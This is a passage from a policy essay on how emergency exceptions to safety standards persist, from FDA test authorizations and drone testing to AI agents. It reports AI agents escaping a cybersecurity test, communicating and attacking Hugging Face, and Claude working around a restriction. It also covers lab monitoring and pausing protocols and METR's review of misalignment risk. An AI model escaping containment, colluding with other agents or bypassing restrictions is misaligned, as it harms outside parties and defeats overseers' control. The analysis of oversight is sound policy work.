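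More than 40 devices moved from emergency to ordinary authorization between May 2023 and the end of that year, according to the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2023*. By December 2025, the FDA's list of tests with ordinary authorization had 70 entries: 39 molecular, 28 antigen and 3 antibody tests. The agency had given emergency authorization to about 400 tests and home collection kits by the time it wrote its *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*. At most about one in six has therefore converted, and the true share is lower because the list includes repeat clearances and products that never had an emergency authorization.

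Some of the conversions involved an improved product. Abbott's entry is for "ID NOW COVID-19 2.0", and Aptitude Medical Systems' *Aptitude Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance of Next-Generation Metrix® COVID Test* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a next-generation version of the Metrix test in September 2026. In these cases, only the emergency product's successor met the old standard.

What happened to the other tests is much less clear. McCarty (2022), in *FDA revokes 5 COVID test EUAs at request of sponsors*, took five withdrawals in one day as a sign that parts of the market were saturated. There is no public total for such withdrawals, and the FDA's databases don't list the devices it refuses to clear. Hundreds of tests may have disappeared because they weren't good enough, or because too few people were still buying tests to justify the cost of an application. Only the first explanation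 would be cause for concern, since it would mean Americans had relied on inferior tests for years.

Older emergencies suggest that emergency permissions can last for years when nobody sets an end date. *Emergency Use Authorization*, the FDA's main page on the subject, still lists tests for MERS and H7N9 bird flu from 2013 and for Ebola from 2014 as current. In 2024 the health secretary widened the H7N9 finding to cover pandemic influenza A viruses in general. The emergency authorization for a nerve-agent poisoning injector remained in effect after the injector won ordinary approval in 2018.

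This probably does little harm. Few Americans ever take an Ebola test, and with so few patients a manufacturer would struggle to run an ordinary trial. In CAP Today's *For SARS-CoV-2, clearing the air on EUA tests*, the pathologist Daniel Rhoads said in 2023 that he wouldn't be surprised if the FDA left some low-risk Covid-19 authorizations alone for the same reason. But it means a temporary permission can last 13 years without anyone deciding that it should.

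### From the Predator to the Reaper

The United States sent the Predator to war in 2001 although testers had judged it ineffective and unsuitable. In 2009 the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) found its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, suitable for use and effective in what the Air Force called the "killer" role, according to the office's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*. The Reaper destroyed its targets with 29 of 35 laser-guided bombs and 24 of 27 Hellfire missiles. Both rates are higher than the armed Predator's 12 out of 16, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

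Testers didn't assess the Reaper's other main role, finding its own targets as a "hunter", because the radar that sees through cloud wasn't ready. The Air Force also deferred 14 other requirements to later tests. The testers asked for further trials outside the desert, so the aircraft had passed without facing much of the weather that had troubled the Predator.

The Reaper fell furthest short on reliability. The requirement was 500 hours between critical failures (those serious enough to threaten the mission), and the Reaper achieved 32.8. If failures strike at random, it had about a 65% chance of completing a 14-hour flight without one, compared with 97% if it had met the requirement. The testers thought 500 hours was unachievable and advised the Air Force to consider a more realistic figure. Crews reported that the shortfall had not hurt their missions.

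Lowering a target like this may correct a mistake, if nobody had good reason to ask for 500 hours, or it may just reduce the standard to what the aircraft already achieves. Evaluators can tell which by working out how much reliability the missions need and testing against that number. According to DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper*, by 2011 the Air Force still had no achievable target and no plan for reaching one.

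The same 2011 assessment is the best evidence on whether combat use improved the Reaper. Combat units got new sensors quickly, and the aircraft remained effective on their missions. But urgent requests from the field and faster production took priority over the planned improvements. The full test of the finished design was delayed until fiscal 2014, and the programme had no current approved test plan. The Air Force still had permission to build 48 of the existing model a year.

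The basic design didn't come from the war either, since a prototype flew in February 2001, before the Afghan campaign. The war seems to have improved the features commanders were asking for and delayed those they had learned to do without.

### Higgs and Vaughan on why exceptions last

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that government powers expand in each crisis and shrink afterwards, but not all the way back, like a ratchet. He thought this happened because emergency programmes acquire staff and beneficiaries who defend them, courts approve emergency measures that later serve as precedents, and the public gets used to those measures. His evidence came from American history, mainly the two world wars and the Depression. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law against trading with the enemy.

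The main criticism of the ratchet effect is that governments also grow for other reasons, such as rising wealth and ageing populations. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States did. Governments can also shrink nearly to their earlier size after an emergency. US federal spending fell from over 40% of national output in 1944 to under 12% in 1948, compared with about 10% in 1940, and the government ended rationing and most price controls within two years of the war. Anyone who studies only the measures that survived will overestimate the ratchet effect.

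Higgs's account fits the emergency authorization power better than it fits individual products, because the Covid-19 products can lose their authorizations while officials put the power to new uses. Congress created the power with weapons such as anthrax in mind, but in 2025 the health secretary invoked it for animal drugs against a parasitic fly, the New World screwworm. On 31 August 2026, two months after announcing the end of the Covid-19 authorizations, the department issued a declaration, published in the Federal Register, for battlefield pain drugs.

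In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how standards can slip without anyone gaining power or breaking a rule. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a known weakness in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. Engineers first saw hot gas damage a seal in 1981. They analysed the damage and concluded that there was still a safety margin, and NASA flew again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look acceptable, until a launch in unusually cold weather killed all seven crew. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

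Her evidence was unusually detailed, drawing on NASA's internal records and interviews with the people involved. But it covers only one case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Organizations accept small deviations all the time, and most don't lead to disaster, so the theory can't be used to predict which ones are dangerous. Some critics also think it puts too little blame on managers, since engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against the launch the night before it took place. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years in which NASA had got used to foam striking the shuttle, supports her account, but it happened at the same agency.

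Vaughan's theory would predict the Reaper crews' view that frequent critical failures did no harm. But the crews would say the same if the 500-hour target had been pointless. Crew surveys can't show which explanation is right, which is a reason to have someone outside the programme decide.

### Ways to bring a standard back

Four mechanisms recur in these cases. They differ most in what happens when everyone is busy with something else.

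| Mechanism | If nobody acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The exception ends | Officials keep renewing it |
| Duty to collect data | The exception continues | The data don't answer the question |
| Independent review | The exception continues, unless the reviewer can end it | The agency carries on regardless |
| Liability that returns | Injured people can sue again | The government extends the shield |

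An expiry date is in principle the strongest of these measures, but legislators can remove it. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, though the expiry date did at least force a vote. An expiry date works better if renewal requires new evidence, because otherwise the easiest course is to extend it.

Requirements to collect data during an emergency often produce less useful evidence than intended. The FDA lets manufacturers support an ordinary application with data from emergency use. At the 2023 webinar, Richard Montagna, a test developer, pointed out that his company had access to millions of results from its own test but no second test to compare them with. Such results can't establish sensitivity or specificity, however many there are. The authority has to specify the comparison at the start, as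 the FDA did when it told the maker of the Covid-19 armband to check its red and green lights against laboratory tests.

Independent review changed the FDA's rules for the next epidemic, but slowly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made its recommendations in May 2022. In September 2025 the FDA responded by publishing formal criteria for when it will tolerate unapproved tests, according to CLP's *FDA Issues Finalized Guidance*. The testing office criticised the Reaper's reliability target in 2009 and 2011, but production continued. EASA's doubts about relying on a lone airline pilot had more effect because the plan needed EASA's approval.

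Liability may be the last part of the standard to return. The health department amended its Covid-19 liability declaration four times in 2020 (Federal Register, 2024). It has since extended some of the protection through 2029, three years past the end of the device authorizations. According to the American Hospital Association's notice *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*, pharmacists who give Covid-19 tests or vaccines keep this protection whether or not an emergency declaration is in force. There may be good reasons to protect a pharmacist who uses an approved test correctly, but weak evidence and a lack of time are no longer among them.

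### Why a shortage has no end date

The health secretary could justify ending the Covid-19 authorizations because ordinary products had replaced the emergency ones. A country short of carers or doctors may never have enough of them to end its exception, and the exception itself reduces the pressure to fix the shortage. If a care home runs on 18 workers instead of 20 for ten years, it will plan its budget, rooms and night shifts around 18, and going back to 20 will look like a new expense.

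Tying the exception to the shortage would help a little. A regulator could withdraw it in any district where vacancies fall below a set level, which would at least stop homes with plenty of applicants from using it. But employers influence vacancies through the wages they offer, so one that wanted to keep the exception could offer too little to fill its posts.

A better approach is to tie the expiry date to the evidence. The regulator could permit the system for three years, for example, while a trial compares it with ordinary staffing. If the system does well enough, it gets a permanent standard. If it fails or nobody finishes the trial, the permission ends. Utah's 12-month agreement with Doctronic comes closest to this. Ending a permission is harder when the alternative is no service at all, as it might be in a Japanese mountain village. The regulator would then have to keep a system that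 had failed its trial, find the money for staff, or help people move.

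## How necessity is invoked for AI agents today

Governments and companies now invoke necessity to justify AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The same five premises apply: the harm is urgent, no alternative is available in time, the exception would lower expected harm, the risk is shared fairly, and the exception will end. The US military cites a race with its rivals, AI companies cite what their competitors might release, and cyber defenders cite attackers who will soon have similar tools. The EU has written an exception for future emergencies into law.

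### The Pentagon's AI strategy

In January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy in a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and told staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Hegseth didn't define alignment. In AI research, it means that a model does what the people responsible for it intend, even when nobody is checking, but in an office memo it could also mean agreement between departments. In either sense, he plainly wanted staff to stop waiting for it.

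Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes Hegseth telling an audience at SpaceX that "we are blowing up these barriers". Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Their makers will have tested them by then, but probably not on the military's own networks and tasks.

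On its face, the board's power extends to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, because those rules are department policy, not law. The directive already allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. That waiver requires someone to show a need for a particular weapon, whereas the new board can act on anything that slows AI down.

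The claim of urgent harm is weak here, because Hegseth's call to act as if at war implies that the country is not at war. His main reason is competitive pressure. He expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", so the exception has no end date. He doesn't estimate the harm from waiting or from deploying, and he applies one judgment about risk to very different systems. One of the strategy's seven main projects, GenAI.mil, gives AI models to three million staff, many of whom do office work and can check a summary for errors. Another develops agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Deploying AI quickly is easy to defend for office summaries, but that defense doesn't justify doing the same for agents that help find and attack targets.

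Hegseth has a point about old requirements, because the Predator was worth having even though it had failed its tests. But it had at least been tested. Hegseth's memo requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy, and bases later funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for missions. Mission results may reveal some failures, but the memo doesn't require anyone to count them.

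Much of the department's visible action since then has concerned its suppliers. Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The memo doesn't require the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't easily tell which tests, if any, it has dropped.

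### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

The demand for any lawful use brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the military from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and the two sides went to court.

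In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. Better evidence of reliability could therefore remove his objection, but it would not answer the objection that no machine should ever decide to kill.

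The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate what the military may lawfully do. Neither side was asking for such a weapon at the time. They disagreed about who decides when a model is reliable enough. An army can't let a contractor veto operations in the middle of a war. But the maker usually knows a product's failures best. If a defibrillator company said its device misread children's hearts, a hospital would need very good evidence before using it on a child.

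### The June memorandum on reliability and control

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders security agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets a standard. As Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, summarises it, AI must perform as required, hold up beyond expected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable when it drifts. Agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off. The memorandum is much more careful than Hegseth's memo, but it gives no general figure for sufficient reliability, and the agencies that want the systems will also test them. An agency can keep buying a system that its own testers have criticised, as happened with the Reaper.

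The memorandum also bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing a deployed system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the model off until an official agrees.

The Pentagon had 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09. Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the survey experiments on autonomous weapons and later oversaw Pentagon policy on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change in the June memorandum. He worries about whether the administration will follow it. He and Nguyen want Congress involved, and Nguyen wants it to put the revised weapons rules into law. The board could not then waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

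### When a competitor deploys without safeguards

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability triggers. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and the three best known all make some allowance for careless competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that a model won't carry out sabotage, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that people could misuse, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that "the marginal risk added by our external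 deployment is likely low" if similar models with few mitigations are already public.

| | What a rival's weak safeguards can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires in the same area of capability | It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change, not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Whether it holds a model back until it meets the industry-wide recommendations | It must publish an analysis of competitors and benefits; if the comparison plays a major role, its board and an oversight trust must approve |
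| Google DeepMind | How much risk it thinks a public release adds | None specific to the comparison, which is one consideration among several |

Anthropic changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a policy that separates its own plans from what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind makes the related point that some mitigations protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

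This is the comparative rule from the defibrillator on the ferry, with a competitor's model as the baseline. The argument has some force when the risk is misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little from a second one. But it is more harmful when several companies use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one careless company's model leads to ten serious attacks a year, and that each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds only one, because most attackers already have what they need. If two more companies relax theirs, the total rises to 12. If the first company then fixes its safeguards, attacks fall only to 11, because attackers can switch to the other two models. If the other two companies had kept their safeguards, attacks would have fallen to zero. Each of them counted only one added attack, yet together they removed nearly all the benefit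 of the first company's fix.

The argument that a developer can relax its safeguards because rivals have weaker ones barely works for a model that misbehaves by itself, since a rival's runaway agent doesn't make the developer's own any less harmful. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this. It considers other companies' deployment safeguards when judging misuse, but not when judging models that might undermine control of AI development. In both cases, it still compares its security against theft with that of other companies.

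Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The promise doesn't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the main change as dropping the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but still thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of being honest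 about the change, but it doesn't make the weaker promise any safer.

Critics of the other two frameworks question how strict they were to begin with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI hasn't committed itself to much, because the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the company relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. OpenAI's condition that it must announce any change is therefore valuable, because it would at least give outsiders something to dispute.

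As arguments from necessity, all three clauses are strongest on the comparison of harms and weakest on how the exception ends. None sets a deadline for the company to restore the stricter safeguards after the competitor improves. In Anthropic's case, the emergency is also still hypothetical, since the company wrote in its July 2026 text that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

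In April 2026 Anthropic invoked necessity to justify releasing a new model to fewer people than usual. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in their own software. The flaws the model had found included one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

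The urgency was real, but its extent is uncertain. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. If attackers could expect similar tools within the year, a head start of a few months for defenders was worth having. Keeping Mythos from everyone would have avoided the risk of a leak but left the flaws in place.

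Anthropic helped create the danger, which complicates its case. Like the hospital that underpaid its nurses, it is partly responsible for the need, so it should answer for what follows even if defenders are right to accept its help. The choice of partners also matters for fairness. Everyone who uses a large company's repaired software benefits, but a small clinic with its own old system faces the risk of better hacking tools without getting early access.

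The restricted period lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Such a filter can make the same two kinds of error as a defibrillator. It can miss an attacker, or it can send a security engineer's legitimate question to the weaker model. Two months is also a short time to repair software. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and millions of users have to install it, while attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was.

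Even so, this is the best of the current cases. Anthropic limited who could use the model while the danger was least understood, and its first users had a direct interest in preventing harm. The restricted release was stricter than the ordinary standard for a commercial model, which is unusual for a decision based on need. The June release is harder to judge, because most of its users had no urgent need for a model of that class.

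### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system, for example one that ranks emergency calls. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, security and human oversight. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority permit a system before the assessment is complete, on these conditions:

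- somebody makes a justified request, for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets;
- the authority concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements;
- the permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead without undue delay;
- the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states.

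The other states and the Commission have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to someone's life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If they are refused permission, they must stop immediately and throw away the results.

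Article 46 changes the standard less than US emergency authorization does. The FDA can accept a product that "may be effective", while the European authority must conclude that the system already meets the full requirements, with only the formal proof coming later. Developers ordinarily carry out their own assessments for many high-risk uses, so the authority's review may be more independent than the ordinary procedure requires. However, it is difficult for an official to conclude in an emergency that a system meets the requirements before the work meant to establish this has been done.

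The article sets a good standard for urgency, and its list of accepted reasons doesn't include fear of a competitor. The exception also ends when the evidence is complete, though the article sets no maximum number of days. Unlike the FDA's rules, it has no explicit test of whether an adequate alternative exists. The Act doesn't cover systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it couldn't restrain a European version of Hegseth's strategy.

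Article 46 has had little chance to be used so far, because nobody needs an exemption from the high-risk rules until they apply. Under the original timetable, they would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. A general postponement also relaxes the rules far more than Article 46 could, since it covers every high-risk system in the category, including those nobody urgently needs.

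### What OpenAI suspended after its agents escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Reliability figures for single agents would have been a poor basis for predicting that many agents would fail together, because the agents could share what they had learned.

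*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it fails when the estimate of danger is wrong.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned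 reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in tests. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff receive a serious alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI presumably had the resources to do this before July, so the incident changed its view of the risk more than its ability to monitor.

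In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level.

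OpenAI followed its written rule even though doing so was expensive, and didn't use its competitor clause to avoid the delay. It then announced that it would revise the framework, which could make the next version stricter or looser. By mid-November it was selling a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

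California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The company has no protection like the declaration that shielded makers of Covid-19 products from liability.

### Anthropic's delays and METR's review

In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It continued releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

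*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its newest model because the filters that detect misuse weren't good enough, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access", and will experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new model to help train the next one.

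In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but argues that companies and governments should slow it down. He hopes that a careful leading company will push others to copy its practices, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so a strategy that encourages others to race as well is not worthwhile. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

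The delay is evidence against a strong version of the argument from competition, which says that rivals leave a company no choice. Anthropic held back a finished model for six weeks on its own. But a six-week delay is much easier for a company near the front than for one that is falling behind, and nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would accept a delay of six months.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report that assessed the evidence behind such decisions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect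 a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this, since it allows an early case for safety to rely heavily on what models can't do. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so the company will need better evidence to keep making the same claim. METR can publish its doubts but can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision, but the board and the trust must also approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

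## What the cases predict for more capable AI agents

The FDA waived its review of antibody tests when it was short of time, and Japan let some care homes employ fewer people when it was short of carers. Each authority cut the part of the standard that required what was scarce. The same pattern appears in most of the other cases, and it leads to predictions about AI agents that could turn out to be wrong.

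| Case | Pressure | Baseline | What moved | Who bore the risk | Were failures visible? | Did the standard return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 antibody tests | Acute emergency | Hardly any antibody testing | Evidence | People who trusted the results, and those they met | Yes, once a laboratory checked the tests | Partly, after seven weeks |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Acute emergency | No vaccine | Evidence and liability | People who took it | Yes, through monitoring | Evidence did, after eight months; liability only partly |
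| Predator | War | Pictures that were days old | Performance | People on the ground, once it carried missiles | Crashes were; wrong strikes often weren't | Partly, with its successor |
| Ukraine's guided drones | War | Piloted drones that jamming brings down | Evidence | Soldiers and nearby civilians | Misses are; wrong targets seldom | Not yet, though testing has increased |
| Japanese care homes | Chronic shortage | Often a fully staffed home | Supervision | Residents | Poorly, since the required figures omit falls | No, and the exception has no end date |
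| Utah prescriptions | Chronic shortage | A doctor, a video call or a lapsed prescription | Supervision | Patients | Yes, while doctors check every renewal | Undecided; the agreement is temporary |
| Japanese driverless buses | Chronic shortage | Sometimes no bus | Very little; operators made the task easier | Passengers and passers-by | Yes | It hardly fell |
| One airline pilot in the cruise | Cost, and a forecast shortage | Two pilots | Nothing | Nobody, because EASA did not accept the plan | No such flights took place | It never fell |

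Eight hand-picked cases are too few to support statistical conclusions. They also come from authorities that keep records and countries where reporters can ask questions, so they could not include any relaxation of safety standards that nobody wrote down.

### Four predictions and how they could fail

| Prediction for AI agents | Cases behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities short of time cut testing first, and those short of staff cut human review first. Official performance targets fall last. | Antibody tests, vaccine and guided drones; care homes and Utah | An agency lowers its accuracy target but keeps its tests and reviewers |
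| An exception made for people without a service soon covers people who have one. | Care homes, Utah, the intensive-care software CLEWICU | Regulators check that each user lacks an alternative, and turn the others away |
| A relaxed standard returns within about a year if outsiders can test the agent cheaply and someone can withdraw it. Otherwise it stays relaxed. | Antibody tests; the Reaper's reliability target | An agent that is easy to test stays in use long after failing |
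| A standard holds where an independent safety body must approve the system before launch. | Airline pilots and driverless buses | Such a body waives approval because of a shortage or a rival |

Some of the evidence already contradicts these predictions. The military sent the Predator to war with known performance failures, and the FDA, a safety regulator, waived its own review. The prediction about what gets cut first deserves the most confidence because it has a simple explanation. The prediction about independent approval deserves the least because it rests on two cases and the FDA's waiver counts against it.

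### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The design of Utah's trial relies on errors being independent. If doctors check 1,250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate is probably below about 0.24%. But thousands of copies of an agent may share a fault that appears only after an update or in one unusual situation, and the 1,250 checks would provide little evidence about it. Shared faults weaken the prediction that standards return within a year, because nobody has a reason to act while the early record looks clean. A large failure may then bring a faster response than many small ones would, as when OpenAI suspended research runs right after its agents' attack in July.

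Agents are also more general than a product like an antibody test, which can only test for antibodies. An agent that a hospital bought to write letters could order drugs if someone gave it a password and a new instruction. This weakens the prediction that independent approval protects a standard, because the hospital may never launch a new product that a regulator could refuse.

Some errors stay hidden through testing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected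 what doctors already suspected. An advanced agent could also behave well during testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem. Even if they are right, hidden errors make it less likely that a bad agent will lose its permission quickly.

Harm to outsiders has a similar effect. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which produced a blast of 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. Fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people. The failure was highly visible, yet the United States kept testing at Bikini Atoll until 1958. Patients who received faulty antibody tests could complain to the government that had allowed the tests, but people outside the country or company that runs an agent may have no such authority to turn to.

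Finally, an agent can become hard to remove. A laboratory can throw away a bad test kit and order another, but a benefits office that has run on agents for five years may have no staff left who can do the work, so switching the agents off would stop the payments. Early deployment was unwise in the hospital example because it was also hard to reverse, and the same difficulty helps exceptions to safety standards last.

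Four of these five differences weaken the prediction that failures will bring the old standard back. The prediction about what gets cut first is less affected, because it depends much more on what the authority is short of than on the machine.

### Bostrom's surgery argument

The most ambitious argument from necessity concerns superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so going without it isn't safe either.

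His simplest model offers two choices, launching now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if that rate never rose with age, they could expect to live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give everyone this death rate, and that a failed one would kill everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives a longer expected life when:

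(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.029

*x* < 0.971

On these assumptions, launching is better at any risk below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It also falls if people care less about years far in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of about 44%. At that rate, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best launch time as "never" for a 50% risk if safety research makes no progress.

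#### When to launch

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while research makes it safer. Suppose the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, about 2.5% of people die each year, and there is no discounting. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, barely enough to offset the deaths during that year. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is a little over nine years, or 11.3 years with the 3% discount rate.

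In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slows as they run out of easier problems. Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests help in his model even though they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to change course when a test fails.

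#### Objections and replies

The model counts only people alive now. It assumes that everyone shares in the long life, that death is the only bad outcome, and, in the basic version, that no other medical advance extends life much. Bostrom also tries a version in which ordinary medicine cuts death rates sharply before launch. This makes the best pause longer, though not dramatically at a 3% discount rate.

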